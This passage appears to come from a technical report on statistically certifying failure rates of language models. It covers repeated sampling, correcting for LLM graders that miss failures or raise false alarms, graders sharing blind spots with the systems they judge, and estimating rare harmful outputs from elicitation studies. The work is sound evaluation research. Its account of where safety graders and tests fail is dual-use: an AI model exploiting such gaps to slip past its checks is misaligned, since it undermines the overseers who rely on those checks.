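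New wordings can be a better use of calls than exact repeats. Messing used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to simulate tests with a fixed number of calls. One plan added questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then added new wordings of the prompt. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this plan. With more calls, the plan also had about half the error of asking each question once in a single wording, which stopped improving when the questions ran out.

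*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos or extra spaces. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in results for most of the open-weight models tested, and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each version ran only once, so some of that variance came from ordinary sampling. New wordings help only if they resemble what users write, and they are not fully independent inputs, because versions of one question tend to fail together.

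### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, instead uses many repeats on few inputs. The name comes from tests that expose electronics to heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater gave the 90 prompts mentioned earlier, five from each of 18 risk categories, to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The shallow test sampled three responses per prompt at temperature zero. The deep test sampled 100 per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

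In the shallow test, Gemma and GPT-OSS had similar safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature zero, their failure rates were 19.5% for Gemma and 7.8% for GPT-OSS. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide important differences between models.

The number of repeats can't explain this gap. Testing with 3 or 100 responses per prompt estimates the same average, but 100 gives a more precise estimate. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The shallow test gave half marks to a response that neither refused a harmful request nor clearly helped with it, while the deep test counted it as a failure. Under the shallow test's scoring, the deep results would be about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, so something else must have differed too. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a second paper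 on the method, acknowledges that the two scores are not the same measure.

In the second paper's shallow test, failures were concentrated in a minority of prompt–model pairs. About 14.4% of responses failed, but 81.7% of pairs had no failures in three attempts. If every pair had failed at the same rate, only 63% would have had none. Pooled over the four models, these figures imply a ρ between 0.68 and 0.84. If the same range holds for the deep test, its 9,000 responses per model at temperature zero gave only as much information about the failure rate on similar prompts as about 110 to 130 independent trials would.

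Sampling each prompt many times is much better for finding prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 times. Broadwater's estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

### Claims that need repeats

The zero-failure rule also applies to a claim about p(x) on a particular input, with repeats in place of new inputs. An input with a p(x) of 1% has a 37% chance of passing all 100 of 100 repeats and about a 5% chance of passing all 300 of 300.

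An earlier example required p(x) to be at most 2% for each of 50 named inputs. With no failures allowed, this takes 149 repeats of each input, or 7,450 calls. But even a system with a p(x) of 0.1% on every input would almost certainly fail at least one of those calls. Allowing up to two failures per input takes 313 repeats of each, and that system would then pass about 80% of the time.

Testing a limit on the share of bad inputs requires both new inputs and repeats. For example, System A meets the earlier claim that inputs with p(x) above 10% make up at most 0.5% of use. A tester could run 5,990 inputs once each and accept only if none fail, but System A would almost certainly be rejected, because a tester can't tell from a single run whether an input fails 1% or 10% of the time.

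With 100 repeats, the tester can flag an input as bad if it fails at least seven times. An input with a p(x) of 10% gets flagged 88% of the time, and one with a p(x) of 1% gets flagged about once in 14,000 tests. Suppose the tester runs 678 inputs this way and accepts the system only if none get flagged. A system over the limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. System A passes about 95% of the time, and System B passes about 0.1% of the time. The test takes 67,800 calls, over 11 times as many as the single-run test.

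Repeats also help when a tester compares two versions of a system on the same inputs. An input that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between inputs cancels out. The remaining variation comes mostly from sampling, and repeats reduce it. Wang found this pattern in most comparisons of two language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if the tester ignored that both had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats lowered it to between 2 and 4.

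### Choosing N and K

For 95% confidence, the smallest plans for the three forms of claim are:

| Claim | Number of inputs, N | Repeats of each, K |
|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate is at most L | About 3/L, drawn from the operational profile | 1 |
| Inputs with p(x) above t make up at most a share s of use | About 3/(s × d), drawn from the operational profile, where d is the chance of flagging an input whose p(x) is t | Enough to distinguish t from an acceptable p(x) |
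| p(x) is at most L for each named input | Every input on the list | About 3/L |

The first and third plans allow no failures, and the second allows no flagged inputs. For the average failure rate, more than one repeat makes sense only if new inputs are expensive and the tester expects enough failures to estimate ρ. The cost formula then gives K.

The tester should fix N and K before seeing any results, as *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires. Rerunning only the failed inputs and counting a later pass as a pass would lower System A's measured failure rate from 1% to 0.01%.

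A certificate with more than one form of claim needs enough trials for each, but some trials can count toward two claims. If the inputs are drawn at random from the operational profile, the first run of each input also counts as an independent trial of the average failure rate.

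## Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume a grader that flags every failure and no good outputs. Careful people may come close to that, but they are too slow for large tests. A language model is far faster, but it misses some failures and flags some good outputs. Its *detection rate*, d, is the share of real failures it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of good outputs it flags.

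### How mistakes distort the measured rate

If the true failure rate is p, the grader will flag this share of outputs:

measured rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000, the grader detects 90% of failures, and its false-alarm rate is only 0.1%. In a million outputs, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

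The measured rate is 1.09 in 1,000, almost 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged outputs are harmless. When failures are common, the measured rate can instead be too low. At a true rate of 20%, the same grader would give a measured rate of 18.1%.

This grader agrees with a perfect one on 99.9% of outputs, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99.99%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that a high agreement rate does not guarantee a small bias.

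Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, estimating d and f from outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether AI systems seek power, uses the same correction.

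The formula works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, the tester has to know f very precisely. If the tester in the example believes that f is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate is 2.1 in 10,000, twice the true one. If the tester believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. People would have to label about 100,000 good outputs just to get the standard error of f down to 0.01 percentage points.

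### Having people review every flag

A better remedy is to have people review every output the grader flags. In the example, that means 1,090 outputs, or about 18 hours of work at a minute each. If the reviewers judge correctly, the false alarms disappear and the tester no longer needs to know f. The rate of confirmed failures is then p × d, which is lower than the true failure rate p because the grader missed some failures.

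Animal-health officials do the same when they try to show that a country is free of a disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, they usually assume a false-alarm rate of zero, because they follow up every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out.

False alarms can overwhelm reviewers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automatic graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The graders raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, and 99.4% of the flags were false alarms. The team cut this to 88 flags, 43 of them correct, partly by running some graders up to five times and flagging an output only if it failed every run.

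That suits a company with too few analysts, but it is the wrong way to tune a grader for certification. If a single run catches a subtle failure 90% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. A tester who reviews every flag should prefer a grader that flags too much. With a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers in the example would read about 10,100 outputs, but the grader would miss one failure instead of ten. Some graders flag too little by default. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three of four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms.

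### An upper bound that allows for missed failures

Since the confirmed rate is p × d, the true rate is the confirmed rate divided by d. The tester knows neither exactly but can bound both. Let U be an upper confidence bound on the confirmed rate and D a lower confidence bound on the detection rate. If both bounds hold, then

p ≤ U / D

Either bound could be wrong, so the tester computes each at 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% for the result.

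To find D, the tester runs the grader on known failures. If it catches all k of them, D is the detection rate at which this would happen 2.5% of the time, so Dᵏ = 0.025. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a test with no confirmed failures, the requirements are:

| Detection rate to establish | Known failures, all caught | Trials with no confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7,376 |
| 80% | 17 | 4,610 |
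| 90% | 36 | 4,097 |
| 95% | 72 | 3,882 |
| 99% | 368 | 3,725 |

A few dozen known failures are enough for most purposes, since using 368 instead of 36 reduces the number of trials by only 9%. A grader that detects 90% of failures will rarely catch 36 in a row. If it catches 90 out of 100, D is 82%, the test takes about 4,480 trials, and reviewers can expect four or five false alarms.

Suitable failures are harder to find. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is a failure, people would have to read about 360,000 random outputs to collect 36 failures. Testers therefore use past incidents or write failures themselves. The bound then holds only if the grader detects these failures at about the same rate as the system's real ones. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to attacks that a grader misses, and explicitly assumes that the known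 attacks are independent random draws from the attacks that the bound covers.

Each MagicSchool grader was tested on between 12 and 79 known failures and caught all of them. This gives lower bounds on the detection rate from 73.5% to 95.4%. But the team had designed these failures to be unambiguous, dropped the borderline ones, and chosen the graders' settings partly for their success on this set. Rohlfs and colleagues therefore say that the result does not measure detection of failures in general. To get a valid bound, a tester needs to use new examples after settling on the grader.

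Reviewers make mistakes too, especially after reading hundreds of false alarms. If they dismiss 5% of the real failures they see, a 90% detection rate falls to 85.5%. The tester can allow for this by slipping the known failures into the reviewers' queue and counting only those that both the grader and the reviewers catch.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs is a useful check on the grader, but relying on it alone would mean reading about as many outputs as in a test without a grader. If people read s unflagged outputs and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed failures is about 3/s, the same bound they would get from reading s outputs without a grader.

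### Noisy but Valid

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the acceptance limit instead of reviewing flags. People label a small random set of outputs, and the grader labels both this set and a much larger one. The test then has three steps:

1. Estimate d and f from the small set.
2. Convert the limit L on the true failure rate into a limit on the measured rate, L′ = f + (d − f) × L.
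3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, and certify the system only if the measured rate on the large set is below the result.

For a 5% risk of certifying a bad system, the margin is

1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × d(1 − d)/k + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/h )

where n is the number of machine-labelled outputs, k the number of failures that people found in the small set, and h the number of good outputs there. The last two terms make the test stricter when there are few human labels.

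In one of the paper's simulations, the limit on the failure rate is 25% and there are 100 human and 10,000 machine labels. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the formula gives a system an even chance of passing if its true failure rate is about 18.7%. With the human labels alone, the rate would have to be 17.9%, so the machine labels help only slightly. About 98% of the variance under the square root comes from the small human-labelled set, and labelling more outputs by machine would not reduce that part.

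The paper proves that the chance of certifying a system over the limit is at most 5% plus an error term, which shrinks with the square roots of n, k and h. It calls this finite-sample control but doesn't quantify the error term, so the real risk could be well above 5% when k is small. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. A more basic problem is that at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a random set of 100 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tester can't estimate d at all.

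They also derive how good the grader must be for the machine labels to help. With large samples, their test beats human labels alone only if

(d − f)² > [ L² × d(1 − d)/p + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / (p(1 − p))

When failures are rare and the true failure rate is close to the limit, this reduces to roughly f < p × d(2d − 1). So even a grader with no false alarms has to detect more than half of all failures. At a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate must be below about 72% of the failure rate. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that maximum is about 0.007%, and the grader in the earlier example has a false-alarm rate 14 times as high. A system much better than the limit needs an even better grader. If its true failure rate is a tenth of the limit, the grader has to detect over 99% of failures.

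With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the example grader, people would have to label over 3,300 good outputs to give even a perfect system a 50% chance of passing, however many outputs the grader labelled. They could certify the same system without a grader by reading 2,995 outputs. The test is therefore useful for limits of several per cent or more. For rare failures, reviewing the outputs the grader flags takes far less work.

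### Prediction-powered inference and constrained maximum likelihood

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating d and f. Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 other outputs, drawn at random and labelled by people as well, it flags 26 and people find 20 failures. It overcounts by three percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 9%. The uncertainty comes from both sets:

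variance = (variance of the grader's verdicts)/N + (variance of grader minus human)/n

with N machine-labelled and n human-labelled outputs. The method makes no assumptions about how the grader errs. A later version, PPI++, gives the machine labels less weight when the grader is poor.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that prediction-powered inference also typically passed more good systems than their own test. They defend their test by arguing that estimates of d and f help a tester choose a grader.

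Dorner and colleagues show that with any such method, even unlimited machine labels multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. When the grader is no more accurate than the system it judges, this factor is at most two. For the example grader, R² is about 0.07, so a million machine labels would help no more than collecting 8% more human labels. These methods also have people label randomly chosen outputs, which wastes nearly all of their time on good outputs when failures are rare.

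*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood. This method finds the values of p, d and f that best explain both sets of labels together, while keeping d and f within limits. By default, the limits are 75% credible intervals, calculated from the human labels on the assumption that all values of d and f were equally plausible beforehand. The limits prevent extreme estimates when the human-labelled set is small, but they introduce some bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods. A version that treats outputs separately according to the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

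A lower average error does not protect a buyer from accepting a bad system. The paper's theory covers fixed values of d and f, not the intervals it uses in practice. The paper shows that collecting more data does not remove the bias from wrong values, and that errors in f cause most of this bias when failures are rare. For instance, the example grader will probably raise no false alarms on 100 good outputs. The 75% interval for f would then run from 0.13% to 2.0%, which excludes the true value of 0.1%. The measured rate of 0.109% is below this whole interval, so the method would estimate a failure rate of zero. The method may work well for estimating common failures from few human labels, but certification needs a bound on the failure rate.

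### When the grader and the system share blind spots

All of these corrections depend on examples that represent the system's real failures. A grader built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the system and so miss them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

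Suppose a grader catches 90% of ordinary failures but none of those caused by a factual error it shares with the system. If shared errors cause half of all failures, the grader's detection rate is 45%, and the true failure rate is twice what a tester who assumed 90% would calculate. The tester won't notice this if they estimate the detection rate from failures the grader flagged in the past, because it caught every one of those by definition. User complaints, incident reports and errors planted by experts are better sources of known failures because they don't depend on what the grader detects.

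Detection rates also change with the system under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The difference d − f was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration could rank the worse model first with high confidence. A detection rate measured on an old version of a system is therefore weak evidence of the rate on a new version.

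Adding a second grader helps less than it would if graders' errors were independent. Two graders that each miss 10% of failures would both miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 2.9% if their misses had a correlation of 0.21. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that average correlation between the errors of ten graders, and found stronger correlations among the most accurate models, even across providers. Adding a different kind of grader may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that they were often wrong in the same places.

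## Supporting claims about failures too rare to observe

Very low failure limits are impractical to test even with a perfect grader, because a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. Researchers have tried to avoid running that many by extrapolating from riskier inputs, sampling from a model altered to fail more often, searching directly for failing outputs, and using evidence from before the test. Accepting a system requires an upper bound on its failure rate that is below the limit. Lower bounds are much easier to get, but one above the limit only justifies rejecting the system.

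### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Suppose that 900 prompts fail to get dangerous instructions out of a model. How likely is it that one of 90,000 similar prompts will succeed? Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, answer this with the *elicitation probability* of each prompt, which is p(x) for one chosen kind of failure. Even a prompt that the model refuses almost every time has some small p(x), and the highest values in the test give a hint of what a larger set would contain. The forecast has four steps:

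1. Measure p(x) for every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)). Probabilities of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ become −2.91, −2.63 and −2.22.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n prompts, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

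On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so extending the line gives an exponent of 4.5 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, which is a failure probability of about 1 in 2,400.

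The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They also assume that the test prompts reach far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold, and that the prompts in service come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt would violate this last assumption.

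To test the forecasts on misuse, they had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, a failure meant one fixed harmful sentence, because its probability can be read off the model's token probabilities without any sampling. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts from 900 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. Across all settings the figure was 72%. The comparison method fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts instead of a line to the top ten:

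| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest prompt, in powers of ten | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of any failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 320) |

The line is clearly better, but some of its forecasts are far off. If 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

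A model can reveal the same information in many different sentences, so the probability of any one sentence understates the real risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per prompt and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability of the keyword appearing, across prompts, would exceed 0.5.

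These forecasts can't support acceptance. A third of them were too low, they come without a confidence bound, and Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts. The method also can't predict failures that don't occur in milder form on other prompts. If a system always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and behaves normally on the rest, there is a 91% chance that a test of 900 prompts will include none of the bad ones, and the ten highest scores will then show no trace of them. A high forecast doesn't prove that the system is over the limit, but it is a good reason to delay a release and look for the prompts that cause the failures.

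### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from an altered model that fails often, then scales each failure down to allow for the alteration. With k sampled outputs, the estimate is

p(x) ≈ (1/k) × the sum of Pr(y | original) / Pr(y | altered) over the outputs y that fail

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. Of 100 replies from the altered model, 48 are that answer. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 48 × 0.0002/100 = 0.000096, which is 4% below the true rate. A hundred replies from the original model would contain no failure 99% of the time.

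If there is a second harmful answer, B, which the original model gives with a probability of 0.0009 and the altered model with only 0.00001, the true failure probability is 0.001. In 99.9% of tests with 100 replies, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.0001, ten times too low. In the other 0.1%, B appears with a weight of 90 and the estimate is about 0.9. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct when averaged over many tests, but almost every individual test makes the model look safer than it is.

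Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the altered model by steering. They average the model's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference between the two averages to its activations as it generates text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the prompts.

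In tests of five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples without a failure only establish an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure probability.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, and Angell and colleagues left out requests whose samples contained no failure. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would produce no failures 37% of the time. For one request, they estimate that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling. When they reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model, the estimate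 for the riskiest version was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. Even a perfect estimate for one request is therefore little help in predicting the failure probability of similar requests.

The method also requires the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) find rare replies without building an altered model. They repeatedly cut a reply at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and keep or discard the new version by a rule that favours unusual replies. They combine runs that apply this rule at different strengths to estimate how common such replies are in ordinary use. They demonstrated this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and one of the rare events was a story that is very hard to read.

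### Why an unbiased estimate can reject but not accept

An unbiased estimate of a failure probability can be used to set a lower bound on that probability. The estimate can't be negative, so it is 20 or more times the true probability at most 5% of the time (Markov's inequality). If importance sampling gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, the tester can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least 1 in 20,000. That is enough to reject a system whose limit for that prompt is 1 in 100,000, provided that the flagged outputs are real failures.

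There is no matching upper bound, as answer B shows. To accept a system, the tester has to assume that the altered model produces every important kind of failure reasonably often, and the failures that would break this assumption are the ones nobody has thought of. One safeguard is to draw half of the replies from the original model, which limits every weight to at most two. But the tester would then find B at only about half the rate of direct sampling, so in the worst case using the altered model has no advantage over direct sampling.

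### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester needs a score for how close an output or input is to failure. The tester draws a batch of samples, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, makes new samples similar to those, keeps the top 10% again, and so on. If it takes five steps to reach failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this method needs about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct sampling with a relative error of 10%.

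A good score is hard to find. Wang and colleagues take theirs from the internal states of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Because a high score does not always mean a failure, they then multiply by a correction factor estimated from labelled examples. Their estimates of how often a population of mostly harmless users would get past a model's safeguards were within 2.6% of reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. They also prove a bound on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, which holds wherever the tester stops the process. This bound too helps with rejecting a system but not with accepting one.

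Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to partly written replies. The original model writes many replies in parallel, pausing at checkpoints so that software can group them by the model's internal state or by how harmful they look so far. The software copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. The copies share their group's weight, so one reply with a weight of 0.001 might become ten with 0.0001 each. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished replies that fail. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though poor grouping makes it erratic.

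They tested this on a small story-writing model and a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each run used 14,336 samples. The table includes twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a trained predictor of harm to guide the sampling. The last row follows from the ordinary formulas for direct sampling:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
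|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, one of the best groupings | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% |
| Direct sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |

The two rival methods returned zero far less often than direct sampling would, yet their estimates varied more. Even the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was larger than the probability it was estimating. Its average is close to the reference value, but that value comes from only 13 failures in about a million direct samples, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The differences between the averages in the table therefore mean little.

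For a request about illegal goods on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, direct sampling put the failure probability at 1 in 400. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated it as zero in all five runs, and the weighted ensemble's average estimate was 26% too high.

The weighted ensemble can also be more accurate if the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and recalculated the estimates from the same samples. Importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated their samples on the original kind of failure. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within 15%.

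In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. They compared methods on models with one, two or four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. When both errors were penalized about equally, a form of multilevel splitting performed best on two of the models and nearly tied for best on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, a method that tends to overestimate could do better. A certifier has good reason to prefer overestimates, but a method's tendency to overestimate on tiny models does not guarantee an upper bound for a large one.

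### Searching the tree of possible outputs

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound that has no sampling error and so needs no confidence level. They treat a model's possible replies to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Suppose a search finds a reply that becomes harmful after three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.5. The model starts its reply this way with probability 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015. If the search also finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.0004, then p(x), the probability of a harmful reply, is at least 0.0019. Exploring more of the tree can only raise this number, so the bound holds wherever the search stops.

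The tree is too large to explore fully, so at each step the search expands the branch with the best combined score for probability and resemblance to harmful text, judged from the model's internal activations. A misleading score wastes time and weakens the bound but cannot make it false. When a branch becomes harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops expanding it, so that it doesn't count the same replies twice.

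This shortcut assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. That is reasonable for leaked passwords, but not for a medical answer that gives the wrong dose and corrects it in the next sentence. In such cases, the search should count only finished replies.

The lower bounds vary by many orders of magnitude. For a question about robbing a bank, Nazeri and colleagues let Llama 3.2 3B generate about 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.4. Direct sampling found nothing harmful and put the probability of a harmful output between zero and 10%. The tree search raised the lower bound to 1.3 in a million. On another prompt, the search's lower bound rose from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a temperature of 0.2 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. One bound for Phi-4 was 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which is valid but too small to be of practical interest.

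A lower bound can show that a system is unsafe, but never that it is safe. In the bank example, p(x) could be 1.3 in a million or 75,000 times higher, because the search gives no information about the branches it did not visit. To establish an upper bound of one in a million, the search would have to show that branches with 99.9999% of the probability are harmless, which is infeasible for free-text replies of any significant length.

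Harmful replies found by a search do not always justify rejecting a system. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the ones they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety", but this follows only if the failure rate allowed for that prompt is below the lower bound they established. Most claims also concern the average failure rate over all requests. If a prompt makes up a millionth of requests, a lower bound of one in a million on its failure rate adds only 10⁻¹² to the bound on that average. Some replies may also have been misgraded, because the grader in three of the experiments was a list of three forbidden terms and would have counted a warning that used one as harmful. The search produces the actual replies, so a person can read them before anyone rejects the system.

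### What clean trials add to prior belief

Certifiers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge. They express it as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Unlike a confidence level, the outcome is a degree of belief about this particular system.

The simplest prior treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the belief in each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a run. The probability that the next m trials are clean as well is

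∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After a million clean conversations, there is an even chance that the next million will all be clean, and a 99% chance that the next 10,000 or so will be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise found that a system that has worked for t hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of working for another t hours.

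The flat prior also barely shortens a test. After n clean trials, the posterior probability that p is above a limit L is (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹, so for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95%, the certifier needs 2,994 trials instead of 2,995. A more optimistic prior from the same family has the same effect as adding imaginary clean trials to the real ones. To support a limit of one in a billion with 3,000 real trials, the certifier would need about three billion imaginary ones, and the real trials would barely affect the conclusion.

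Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, is sceptical that a good development process, the usual justification, can support an optimistic prior. There is little data on how reliable the products of any given process are, and even good data would describe the average product, not the one under assessment. His example is the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The evidence included the development process, extensive tests that did not mirror real demands, and an automated analysis that could not handle some of the most complex code. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts agreed that the evidence supported only the weaker claim of one in 1,000. This was judged sufficient after the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined.

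Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system goes into use. Some systems have proved extremely reliable over years of service, but nobody could have shown this in advance.

### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

Later work from the same research centre tries to use prior evidence without requiring a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the certifier states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with it, and reports the least favourable result.

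For example, a certifier might be 90% sure before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and want to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. Write θ for the 90%, ε for 1 in 10,000 and L for 1 in 1,000. After n clean trials, the belief that the system meets the limit is at least

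θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

The number of clean trials then depends on how sure the certifier was at the start:

| Prior belief that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials for 95% belief in the limit | Clean trials for 99% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
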